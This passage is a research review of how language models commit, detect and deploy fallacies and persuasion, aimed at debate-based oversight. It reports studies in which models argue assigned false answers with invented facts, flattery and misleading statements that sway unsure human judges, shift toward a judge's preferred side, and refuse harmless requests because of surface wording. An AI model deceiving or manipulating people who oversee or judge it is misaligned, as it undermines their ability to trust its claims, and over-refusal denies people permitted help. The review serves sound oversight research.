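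The researchers also labelled 200 arguments themselves and marked more of them as irrelevant than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 often labelled an argument a faulty generalization when they labelled it a false cause. GPT-4's labelling may therefore exaggerate the dominance of faulty generalization.

Other tests support this doubt about the types. Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify fallacies from LOGIC, and it chose the right type only 40% of the time, or 49% with their improved prompts. Later models still do poorly on such tasks. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), the best of 11 models, GPT-4.1, scored only 0.56 out of 1 on a group of argument-reasoning tasks that includes naming fallacies. Asking it to think step by step lowered the score to 0.47.

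The arguments in Mouchel and colleagues' dataset are also only 5 to 20 words long, which leaves little room for evidence. In one example, a model argued that school uniforms help students focus on their studies, and GPT-4 labeled this a false cause. The model gave no evidence for the claim, but a person who made the same claim in one sentence might have a good study in mind, and few people would call every unsupported causal claim a fallacy.

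Fallacy detectors often flag good arguments. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this on 150 fallacious and 150 fallacy-free arguments, mostly from Reddit. When asked whether an argument had a logical fallacy, Llama-3.3-70B caught every fallacious argument but also flagged 74% of the fallacy-free ones. A prompt that offered "valid" as an answer cut this to 18.7%. The test was deliberately hard, since about 60% of the fallacy-free arguments had features that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore".

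*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) offers an explanation based on Walton's argument schemes. Good and bad appeals to authority share a scheme, so a detector that has learned to spot the scheme may flag both.

To test this, they had a model write two valid arguments to go with each fallacious one, the first using the same scheme properly and the second using a different scheme on the same topic. A detector trained on news comments had flagged 16.6% of the valid comments in its own dataset, but it flagged 58.9% of the new arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. It also identified the scheme in 85.9% of the new arguments that used a different one, naming the corresponding fallacy even though the writing model had been told to argue validly. Three general-purpose language models showed the same pattern.

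Existing benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they contain few good arguments that resemble fallacies. Singh and colleagues sampled 183 supposedly valid items from four benchmarks, and annotators found only three that used a fallacy's scheme correctly. Many of the others weren't arguments at all, so a detector could classify them correctly without being able to tell good reasoning from bad.

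A rough calculation shows how much false alarms could matter for Mouchel and colleagues' results. Suppose GPT-4 catches every fallacious argument but also flags a share *f* of the valid ones. If it flags a share *r* of all arguments, the true fallacy rate *p* is

p = (r − f) / (1 − f)

GPT-4 flagged only 14% of ChatGPT's arguments after the warning, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been higher than 14%, even if every one was valid. The table is based on the assumption that the false-alarm rate was the same for all the models, with or without the warning.

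| Share of valid arguments flagged | ChatGPT's true rate | Mistral's true rate | Llama-2's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 38% | 55% |
| 5% | 17% | 35% | 53% |
| 10% | 12% | 31% | 50% |
| 14% | 8% | 28% | 48% |

Llama-2's fallacy rate is high whatever the false-alarm rate, but ChatGPT's true rate could be less than half the reported one. Accounting for missed fallacies would raise the estimates again. The better a model argues, the larger the share of its measured rate that comes from false alarms. False alarms may also become more frequent, because good debaters cite experts and make causal claims, which detectors tend to wrongly flag as fallacies.

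### Models arguing over the Ship of Theseus

Mouchel and colleagues' models had nobody to persuade, but Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had models argue with each other in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. The models debated the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has gradually been replaced. The researchers chose it because it has no agreed answer for the models to drift towards.

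Each simulation had 140 agents, all copies of either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. Every agent had an opinion on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In each exchange, one agent argued for its current opinion, and another decided whether to accept the argument and could then move one step along the scale. The researchers varied the starting opinions and which claim the agents discussed, that the ship was the same or that it was different.

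An automatic detector found fallacies in 16% to 27% of the persuaders' statements, depending on the setup. Llama's rate was higher than Mistral's in all six matched comparisons. The most common types were irrelevance, errors of logic, circular reasoning and "fallacies of credibility". Faulty generalization was much rarer than in Mouchel and colleagues' results.

The overall rates look similar to ChatGPT's 21%, but this may be a coincidence. The detector was trained on LOGIC, which contains no valid arguments, so it learned to tell one type of fallacy from another but not to recognize a valid argument. The number of statements it counts as fallacious therefore depends on its confidence cut-off, which Cau and colleagues don't give in their description of the method.

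The types of fallacy are also hard to compare, because the two groups define them differently. Both took the label "fallacy of credibility" from LOGIC, but Cau and colleagues define it as an appeal to ethics or authority, and Mouchel and colleagues as an attack on the speaker's character. The persuaders were also prompted to give "personal arguments", which may have encouraged them to appeal to their own experience.

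The listeners changed their opinions after 54% to 79% of the fallacious statements. Cau and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents were susceptible to fallacies, but they don't report how often listeners changed their opinions after other statements. The listeners may have changed them just as often after good arguments.

### How models answer personal attacks

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, tested newer models and compared them with people. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character, and had five models reply to the same attacks. They sorted the replies into rebuttals, which dispute the accusation, undercutters, which deny that the accusation supports the attacker's conclusion, and counterattacks, which attack the attacker's own character. The table shows the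 results when the prompt described the model simply as a debater.

| Speaker | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT 5.1 | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Average of the five models | 67% | 18% | 15% |

On average, the models counterattacked about half as often as the politicians. Telling them to play the candidate and giving them biographical details from Wikipedia raised the average only to 17%. Their counterattacks were often abusive. Grok, playing a candidate accused of embarrassing women, replied by mocking a beauty queen's weight.

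Gajewska and colleagues attribute the models' restraint to safety training, which discourages hostile language. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. Restraint also varied widely between models, with Gemini 3.0 Pro counterattacking eight times as often as GPT 4.1 mini. Another weakness is that two of the tested models, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, helped a human expert classify the replies.

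These percentages aren't fallacy rates, because a counterattack can be relevant even though it doesn't refute the original accusation. A candidate's honesty matters to voters deciding whom to trust with an office. The study also doesn't show how often models attack first. Presidential candidates are an unusual comparison, because they have strong reasons to damage each other in front of an audience. Ordinary people debating a factual question might counterattack less than the models did.

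### Current models and full-length debates

No published study appears to have counted the fallacies that models from 2025 or 2026 commit in full-length debates without being asked to. In the closest work, Liu and colleagues planted fallacies in model-written debates to measure their effect on judges, and *DeflectBench* tests how readily recent models produce fallacies on request.

The older results suggest that fallacy rates may have fallen. ChatGPT committed fallacies less often than the two smaller models, mainly because it seldom used circular reasoning, and today's models are far more capable than ChatGPT was in 2023. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and a more capable model might also replace crude fallacies with ones that are harder to detect.

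*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on reasoning problems and compared their wrong answers with the mistakes that a psychological theory predicts people will make. Stronger models tended to have a larger share of errors that matched the predicted human ones, with a modest correlation of about 0.4. They may still make fewer such errors in total, because this is a share of their wrong answers, not of all their answers. The problems didn't involve arguing for a side, but if the pattern holds for arguments, the fallacies of strong models may be the ones that human judges are least likely to notice.

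Fallacy rates for short arguments also don't apply to long ones. The rate is the share of arguments with at least one fallacy, so it rises with length even if the quality of the reasoning stays the same. Suppose a debate speech contains 20 short arguments, each with an independent 5% chance of being fallacious. The chance of at least one fallacy in the speech is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At ChatGPT's rate of 21%, it would be 99%. Studies of long debates would do better to count fallacies per hundred words. *DeflectBench* uses a similar measure.

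The mix of fallacies would probably change too. A debater has an opponent to misrepresent or insult, and may face objections that are easier to evade than to answer. Straw men, personal attacks and changes of subject could therefore be much more common in debates than in Mouchel and colleagues' one-sentence arguments, even if the same model wrote both.

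## Will models produce fallacies when asked to?

Recent models can all produce fallacies on request, but some often refuse. Whether they refuse depends more on how someone asks than on the claim under discussion. The main evidence is *DeflectBench*, for which Art Kanke of the University of Minnesota collected 23,990 replies from four 2026 models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

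### How the test worked

Each request asked a model to deflect a claim, meaning to respond without engaging with its substance. Kanke chose 80 claims: 20 true (such as that Tokyo is the capital of Japan), 20 false (such as that the Earth is flat), 20 widely accepted opinions and 20 contested opinions. Most requests named and defined one of three fallacies: whataboutism, ad hominem or red herring. There were 15 versions of the request, and each model answered every version five times for each claim.

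The versions differed mainly in the reason given for the request. Some gave no reason, while in others the user was running a political campaign or openly wanted to manipulate a debating opponent. A coaching version asked the model to write an example to help students recognise manipulation. One version let the model choose among the three fallacies, and two asked it to deflect without naming any fallacy.

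Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored the replies without seeing the request or knowing which model had answered it. The table illustrates the four main outcomes with invented replies to the claim that oxygen is the most abundant element in Earth's crust.

| Outcome | What the model does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines | I won't help you dodge that claim. |
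| Soft refusal | Writes the fallacy but undercuts it with disclaimers | You could ask why anyone argues over percentages when an asteroid could hit us, but the claim is well supported and this would only mislead people. |
| Labelled compliance | Names the fallacy just before or after writing it | Here is a red herring: why argue over percentages when an asteroid could hit us? |
| Clean compliance | Writes the fallacy with no label or disclaimer | Why argue over percentages when an asteroid could hit us? |

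The next table gives the results as percentages of each model's replies. A reply can be both a soft refusal and labelled, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Refusal | Any fallacy | Soft refusal | Labelled | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3 | 51.6 | 24.6 | 51.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 1.7 | 33.0 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 99.6 | 3.6 | 19.3 | 79.9 |
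| Grok 4.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 31.4 | 68.9 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about half the time, while DeepSeek and Grok almost never did. When they complied, Claude nearly always named the fallacy, but GPT-5.5 often didn't.

These averages depend on the mix of requests. A fifth of the requests used the coaching scenario, where naming the fallacy is part of the task, and every model labelled at least 89% of its replies in that scenario. In the other requests, Claude still labelled about 99% of the fallacies it wrote, but GPT-5.5 labelled only about half, Grok 15% and DeepSeek 2%.

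### What the refusals depended on

The following table shows how often Claude and GPT-5.5 refused when the request named a fallacy. It leaves out DeepSeek and Grok because neither refused any version more than 2.2% of the time.

| Reason given | Claude: whataboutism | Claude: red herring | Claude: ad hominem | GPT-5.5: whataboutism | GPT-5.5: red herring | GPT-5.5: ad hominem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
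| None | 14.8% | 1.5% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 89.5% |
| Political campaign | 78.2% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Manipulating an opponent | 9.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Coaching students | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 refused all 1,200 of the campaign requests in the table and none of the 1,200 coaching requests, although the claims and fallacies were the same. Claude refused a few coaching requests, partly on the grounds that whataboutism is a response to criticism and a claim like the one about Tokyo isn't a criticism.

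Both models usually refused to write an ad hominem outside the coaching scenario. This may be partly because those requests named a fictional opponent to attack, while the requests for the other two fallacies didn't. But the request that let the model choose a fallacy also named the opponent, and both models refused it only about 1% of the time. Claude had refused 96.5% of the plain requests for an ad hominem, but when given the choice, it picked ad hominem more often than either alternative. It added substantial disclaimers to 75.5% of its replies to this request.

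The claim itself mattered much less. Averaged over all models and requests, the refusal rate ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims. It was 27.1% for fallacious arguments against true claims and 25.5% for those against false claims, such as "The Earth is flat."

The averages somewhat understate how much refusals depended on the claim, because half of the models hardly ever refused. For Claude and GPT-5.5 alone, the gap between the least and most refused claims would be about 22 percentage points rather than 11. Claude refused 54.3% of requests to deflect from true claims, compared with 38.7% for contested ones, while GPT-5.5's rate must have been about 54% for both. Only Claude explained, in eight replies, that it wouldn't deflect from a claim because it was true.

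Kanke thinks a filter that looked at content would produce the opposite of Claude's pattern. That seems wrong, at least for a filter meant to protect the truth, because deflecting from an established fact can only obscure it, whereas people can reasonably argue either side of a contested question. Still, the effect is small compared with the swings of nearly 100 points from changing the request.

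All 80 claims were also fairly harmless, and models are more likely to refuse when the content is dangerous. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violent crime. Every model argued for the harmless statements, and most refusals were for harmful ones. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for clearly harmful acts less than 10% of the time but refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

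### Surface wording or stated purpose?

*DeflectBench* favours an explanation based on refusal triggers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines these as the wording in a harmful training example that is not itself openly harmful. A model trained to refuse such examples may learn to refuse harmless requests with similar wording. A mention of a political campaign could be one such trigger.

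But a stated purpose is also evidence of how the text will be used. A campaign will probably use it on voters, whereas a coach's students will learn to recognise the trick, so a thoughtful person might help the coach and turn down the campaign. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, ruled out using them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. GPT-5.5's refusals to help the campaign are consistent with that policy, but they don't prove that the policy caused them.

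Claude's refusals are harder to explain by the purpose of the request. It refused 78% of a campaign's requests for whataboutism but only 9% of a would-be manipulator's. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's aims for Claude, lists judging a request by superficial features as an error. By that standard, some of Claude's behaviour here looks like a failure of training rather than a considered policy.

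### Requests that name no fallacy

Given a free choice of fallacy, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok most often used an ad hominem. DeepSeek used one in 78.2% of its replies, whataboutism in 45.0% and a red herring in 47.8%, often combining them. GPT-5.5 spread its choices more evenly, with whataboutism the most common at 45.5%.

When the request asked only for a deflection, models mostly produced red herrings. These appeared in 98.2% of DeepSeek's replies and 53.6% of GPT-5.5's, including nearly all of the GPT-5.5 replies that contained any fallacy. This result is nearly true by definition, because the request told the model to avoid engaging with the claim, and a reply that avoids a claim by changing the subject is a red herring.

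It is more informative that the labels mostly disappeared, as the table shows.

| Model | Refused (no reason given) | Clean fallacy (no reason given) | Refused (political campaign) | Clean fallacy (political campaign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.5% | 1.8% | 72.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.8% | 87.5% | 0% | 91.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 98.5% |

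GPT-5.5 wrote an unlabelled fallacy in 91.2% of its replies to the plain request to deflect, but in only 38% on average when a similarly plain request named the fallacy. A model can easily repeat a term like "red herring" when it appears in the request, and the request to deflect contains no such term. Claude, by contrast, refused 67.5% of plain requests to deflect but only 1.5% of plain requests for a red herring, a nearly identical task.

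Nobody has checked the scores against human judgement. The two scoring models agreed about refusal on 98.9% of replies, so the refusal rates are probably reliable. They agreed less often (84.5%) about red herrings, the fallacy that matters most here. Soft refusal is the least reliable category. DeepSeek's replies to the two requests that named no fallacy were scored as 23.6% soft refusals and about 90% clean, although the scoring rules don't allow a reply to be both. A reply probably counted towards a category if either scoring model put it there, which would mean the two disagreed about at least 13% of these replies.

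### Do the differences come from the developers?

*DeflectBench* tested only one model from each company, so it can't separate a developer's approach from the quirks of a single release. Other tests suggest that the developer does matter. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared how 60 models behave when a user pushes them, and found that how a model holds its position, such as whether it warns the user or offers an alternative, depends on its developer. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test of 100 ethical dilemmas in which Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost everything users asked.

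However, a developer's next model can behave quite differently. In the 2026 follow-up by Kowal and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for clearly harmful acts 35% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so almost always. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason for longer, its rate fell to about 25%. So although DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused and Claude and GPT-5.5 showed restraint, their successors may not do the same.

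### A debater told to win

All four models can write these fallacies, since each did so in at least 98% of its replies in the coaching scenario. So only its training, its instructions or the risk of losing can keep a debater from using them. Training isn't enough on its own, because two of the models showed almost no restraint and the other two lost theirs when the request included a respectable reason, which researchers who run a debate to test an oversight method also have.

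Labels, which Kanke suggests could help people monitor models for fallacies, would work poorly in a debate. An instruction to win doesn't name a fallacy, and three of the four models rarely labelled their fallacies when the request didn't name one. A debater also has good reason to omit the label, because a judge who reads "here is a red herring" will presumably discount the argument.

These results, including the 91.2% for GPT-5.5, do not show how often a model would choose a fallacy in a debate. An instruction to deflect rules out answering the claim honestly, whereas a debater told to argue a side can use good arguments if it has any. The models also gave single replies, with no opponent to catch fallacies and no audience to persuade. Many of the replies hardly count as arguments. Grok's clean ones averaged 37 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about two sentences.

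A Google DeepMind experiment comes closer to a debater's situation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a public policy question in conversations with real people that lasted at least five exchanges. A scoring model then checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on other people or groups, and pressure to conform. Unlike Kanke, the researchers tested the scoring model against human labels.

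Gemini used at least one such cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. At the lower rate, a conversation with five replies would have a 37% chance of containing at least one cue, if each reply were equally and independently likely to contain one.

The 8.8% isn't a fallacy rate either. Appeals to fear and pressure to conform overlap with the fallacies of appeal to emotion and appeal to popularity, but false promises aren't fallacies, and the list leaves out straw men and red herrings. The result does show that a model with a side to argue and a person to persuade will sometimes manipulate without being asked to. But Gemini had no opponent, and a model might appeal to fear less if an opponent could point it out each time.

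## Do models argue differently when their assigned side is false?

Models argue differently when their assigned answer is false. They use less mathematics, appeal less often to general principles and make far more false and misleading statements. Whether they still persuade depends mostly on the listener. People who are confident of the right answer often resist, but people who are unsure are about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth.

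The main evidence comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In each, an adviser argued for an assigned answer in conversation with a person, which amounts to consultancy with a human judge.

### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard to get right by intuition, and people in the first two experiments averaged 49% correct. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting.

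Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Its prompt assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The participants' instructions included a warning that the adviser might be wrong, but no mention that it had an assigned answer.

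The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and succeeded if the participant switched.

Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not, and gave some of them a hint ("The correct answer is…") instead of a conversation. In the fourth, everyone received feedback, and some of the advisers were other participants.

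### Tactics for true and false answers

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. On a test set, its labels matched those of two human raters about as closely as the raters' labels matched each other. The table shows how often models used each tactic and whether the tactic is an informal fallacy.

| Tactic | What the label covers | Share of models' conversations | Is it a fallacy? |
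|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Invented facts, faulty reasoning, wrong calculations, or repeating a false answer | 50.9% | Only the faulty reasoning, and then only if the error isn't one of logical form |
| Misleading statements | Irrelevant facts, changes of subject, omissions, misapplied principles, or urging someone to pick a false answer | 36.6% | Often: irrelevant facts and changes of subject are red herrings, but urging alone isn't an argument |
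| Authority | Citing experts, research or institutions | 6.5% | Only if the authority is fake, irrelevant or a substitute for available evidence |
| Analogy | Comparing the problem to something in another field | 12.4% | Only if the two cases differ in a way that matters |
| Flattery | Praising the person's intelligence or reasoning | 32.7% | Not unless the adviser offers the praise as a reason to agree |
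| Acknowledgement | Validating the person's view before correcting it | 57.2% | No |
| Personal questions | Asking about experiences or hobbies | 9.5% | No |
| Mathematics | Calculations or step-by-step mathematical logic | 45.1% | No, though the calculation may be wrong |
| General principles | Citing a scientific or logical principle | 31.0% | No, though the principle may not apply |

Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when their assigned answer was false and in 7% when it was true. They made misleading statements in 68% and 5% of conversations, respectively. The odds of using mathematics (conversations with it divided by conversations without it) were about 2.6 times as high when the answer was true, and the odds of using general principles were about 1.6 times as high.

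The 94% measures false statements, not fallacies, and it's close to automatic. An adviser that has to argue for a wrong answer, such as day 5, gets the "false statements" label just by repeating that answer. The gap in misleading statements is more informative but has a milder version of the same problem, because "You should pick B!" counts as misleading only when B is wrong. The two human raters also agreed less about misleading statements than about any other tactic.

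Advisers misled people without also making a false statement in only 51 of the 3,563 conversations. But a model that relied entirely on true, irrelevant facts would still earn the "false statements" label once it restated its false answer, so the low count may not mean that models prefer outright lies to misleading truths.

The newer GPT-5 was no more truthful than GPT-4.5 when arguing for false answers. On the same questions, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of these conversations, compared with 97% for GPT-4.5, and misleading statements in 84%, compared with 66%.

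When arguing for true answers, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. For example, a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards because the denser air shifts towards the back. A human adviser arguing for this answer claimed that the helium makes the balloon "defy gravity". GPT-5's errors were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments, such as an overestimate of how tall Everest would be if Earth were the size of a billiard ball.

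### Which tactics went with success?

Flattery had the strongest link to success. When an adviser and a participant disagreed, the adviser's odds of success were about 1.55 times as high if it used flattery. For example, that is the difference between a 60% success rate and one of about 70%. Misleading statements had a similar association, with an odds ratio of 1.51. Acknowledging the other person's view and appealing to authority both predicted failure.

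These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An adviser may praise a participant because she has started to agree, or cite authorities because she hasn't. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues analyzed only the adviser's first message and controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, and the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser used it. An experiment that assigned flattery at random would give better evidence of its effect.

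Flattery also can't be essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. AI judges may respond to different tactics. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models gave more weight than people to authority and personal expertise, and less to emotion.

### Techniques that models use unprompted

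Models use some persuasive techniques even when nobody has assigned them a side. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models. Every conversation began with a request for information or advice, and half of the topics might be called personal or political. When the prompt didn't mention persuasion, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit.

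That near-total rate reflects a very broad definition of persuasion. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of replies. It isn't a fallacy, and many ordinary explanations contain it. Framing was next, at 34.3%. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that the presence of a technique doesn't show that a message persuades anyone.

The effect of telling models to be persuasive is more relevant to debate. Framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while encouragement to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies. Framing can be harmless, but a model that emphasises some facts can easily leave out others that the listener needs. A judge would then depend on an opponent to supply them.

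### When does the truth have an advantage?

The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. The table covers conversations in which the adviser and the participant disagreed. It includes only first and final conversations, because in the others the effect of an adviser's track record could be confused with the effect of its current answer being true.

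| Conversations | Participants' average confidence beforehand | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Experiments 1 and 2 | About 90% | 84% | 57% |
| Final, Experiment 1 | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Final, Experiment 4, model advisers | About 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Final, Experiment 4, human advisers | About 90% | 65% | 33% |

On first trials in the first two experiments, true answers had a 27-point advantage over false ones. On final trials, which used the questions participants had been least sure about, true answers had no advantage in either experiment. False answers did slightly better in Experiment 1, though the difference could be due to chance.

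Confidence seems to explain most of this. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the models' truth advantage was about one point for a participant who was 50% confident and 17 points for one who was 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from participants who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, an adviser's estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For participants who had started with the wrong answer, the estimated chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range.

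The truth advantage also seems to depend on conversation. In the part of Experiment 3 without feedback, bare hints changed people's minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false. People presumably need to hear the case for a false answer before they can find what is wrong with it. But among people in that experiment who had conversations without feedback, the advantage on first trials was only six points, which could easily be chance.

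GPT-4.5 struggled to defend some false answers. It conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8% of conversations when assigned a false answer and in one of 1,467 when assigned a true one. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. This is partly because the researchers had dropped the two questions with the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of its conversations when assigned a false answer. As models become better at following instructions, concessions may therefore give the true side less of an advantage.

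The results for unsure people matter most for oversight, because a judge who needs a more capable model's help will often be unsure. A single adviser gave unsure people almost no protection against a false answer.

### Does a bad track record make people more careful?

The next table shows how often advisers persuaded participants in the final conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four. In Experiment 3, the final answer was always false and the participant started out confident and right. In the other experiments, the final answer was true about half the time.

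| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful so far | Mixed so far | Unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

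When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. In Experiment 3, it talked people out of correct answers 48% of the time, even though their average confidence in those answers was 95%. The rate for the adviser that had always been right was 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that only about 3% of these people would have switched at random.

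Bare hints without feedback changed 16% to 19% of answers, so some people deferred to the adviser. The rates were much higher in conversation, which suggests that the arguments caused most of the changes there.

Feedback helped, but not always enough. In Experiment 1, 61% of people who had just watched the unhelpful adviser get four answers wrong still accepted its fifth. They noticed it was unreliable, and gave it only 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life. But they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

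Choosing knowledgeable judges might not help. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who reported more expertise in a subject answered more of its questions correctly at the start, but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant. The study didn't pay people for accuracy, so motivated judges might do better. It is also limited because most participants were students at one American university.

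### Arguing against a model's own beliefs

In these experiments, the model would generally have given the true answer if simply asked, so the truth advantage might come from models arguing better for what they believe. Human advisers in Experiment 4 showed a similar effect. In final conversations, those arguing against their own initial answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. The gap was much smaller for those defending their own initial answer, who succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false.

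Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied belief separately from truth by using questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models each question several times and treated each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They kept the 145 questions for which rewording did not change any model's answer.

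The models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debate had three rounds, and in the main format both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously. The researchers summarised the results with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their prior beliefs than when arguing against them. They also won more often in consultancy when the assigned side matched their beliefs.

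However, GPT-5-chat tended to rate models' arguments against their own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than their arguments for those beliefs. It compared the arguments in pairs, both by the same model on the same question, without being told which one matched the model's belief.

Carro and colleagues read the debate results as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If models are less convincing when they argue for something they don't believe, an honest debater has an advantage even when the judge doesn't know the answer. They suggest that the higher quality ratings may reflect the extra effort of lying, which leads people to give longer and more elaborate accounts. However, they doubt how far this applies to models.

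A less hopeful reading is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. In the main format, every pair of models argued both sides of each question, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. If a judge picked the side it already favoured in 85% of debates and shared the debaters' belief on 90% of questions, the side matching their belief would win 78% of debates (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), even if the models argued both sides equally well.

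That much agreement is plausible because some of the dilemmas were easy, such as whether a student should look up answers online during an exam. The second reading also explains the quality ratings more naturally, because a better argument can lose if the judge has already decided. To choose between the readings, researchers would need to measure the judge's beliefs beforehand and look at the questions on which it disagrees with the debaters.

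Even if models argue better for answers they believe, this helps debate only when those beliefs are true. A model that mistakenly believed silicon was the most abundant element in Earth's crust would then argue best for silicon. The results from human advisers are mildly reassuring. When arguing for true answers, they succeeded about as often if they had initially got the question wrong (57%) as if they had got it right (55%).

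Models might not argue for what they believe even when they can choose their own side, as in the original 2018 proposal. Carro and colleagues offered models this choice after describing a judge whose values conflicted with the model's belief. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

### Both debaters expect to win

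A debater with a weak case might report that it was losing, which would warn a judge or researcher. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether models revise their expectations during a debate. Ten models held 60 debates about public policy and privately stated their chance of winning after each of three speeches.

Since only one side can win, the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to about 100%. But the average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end, after the debaters had read each other's earlier arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance.

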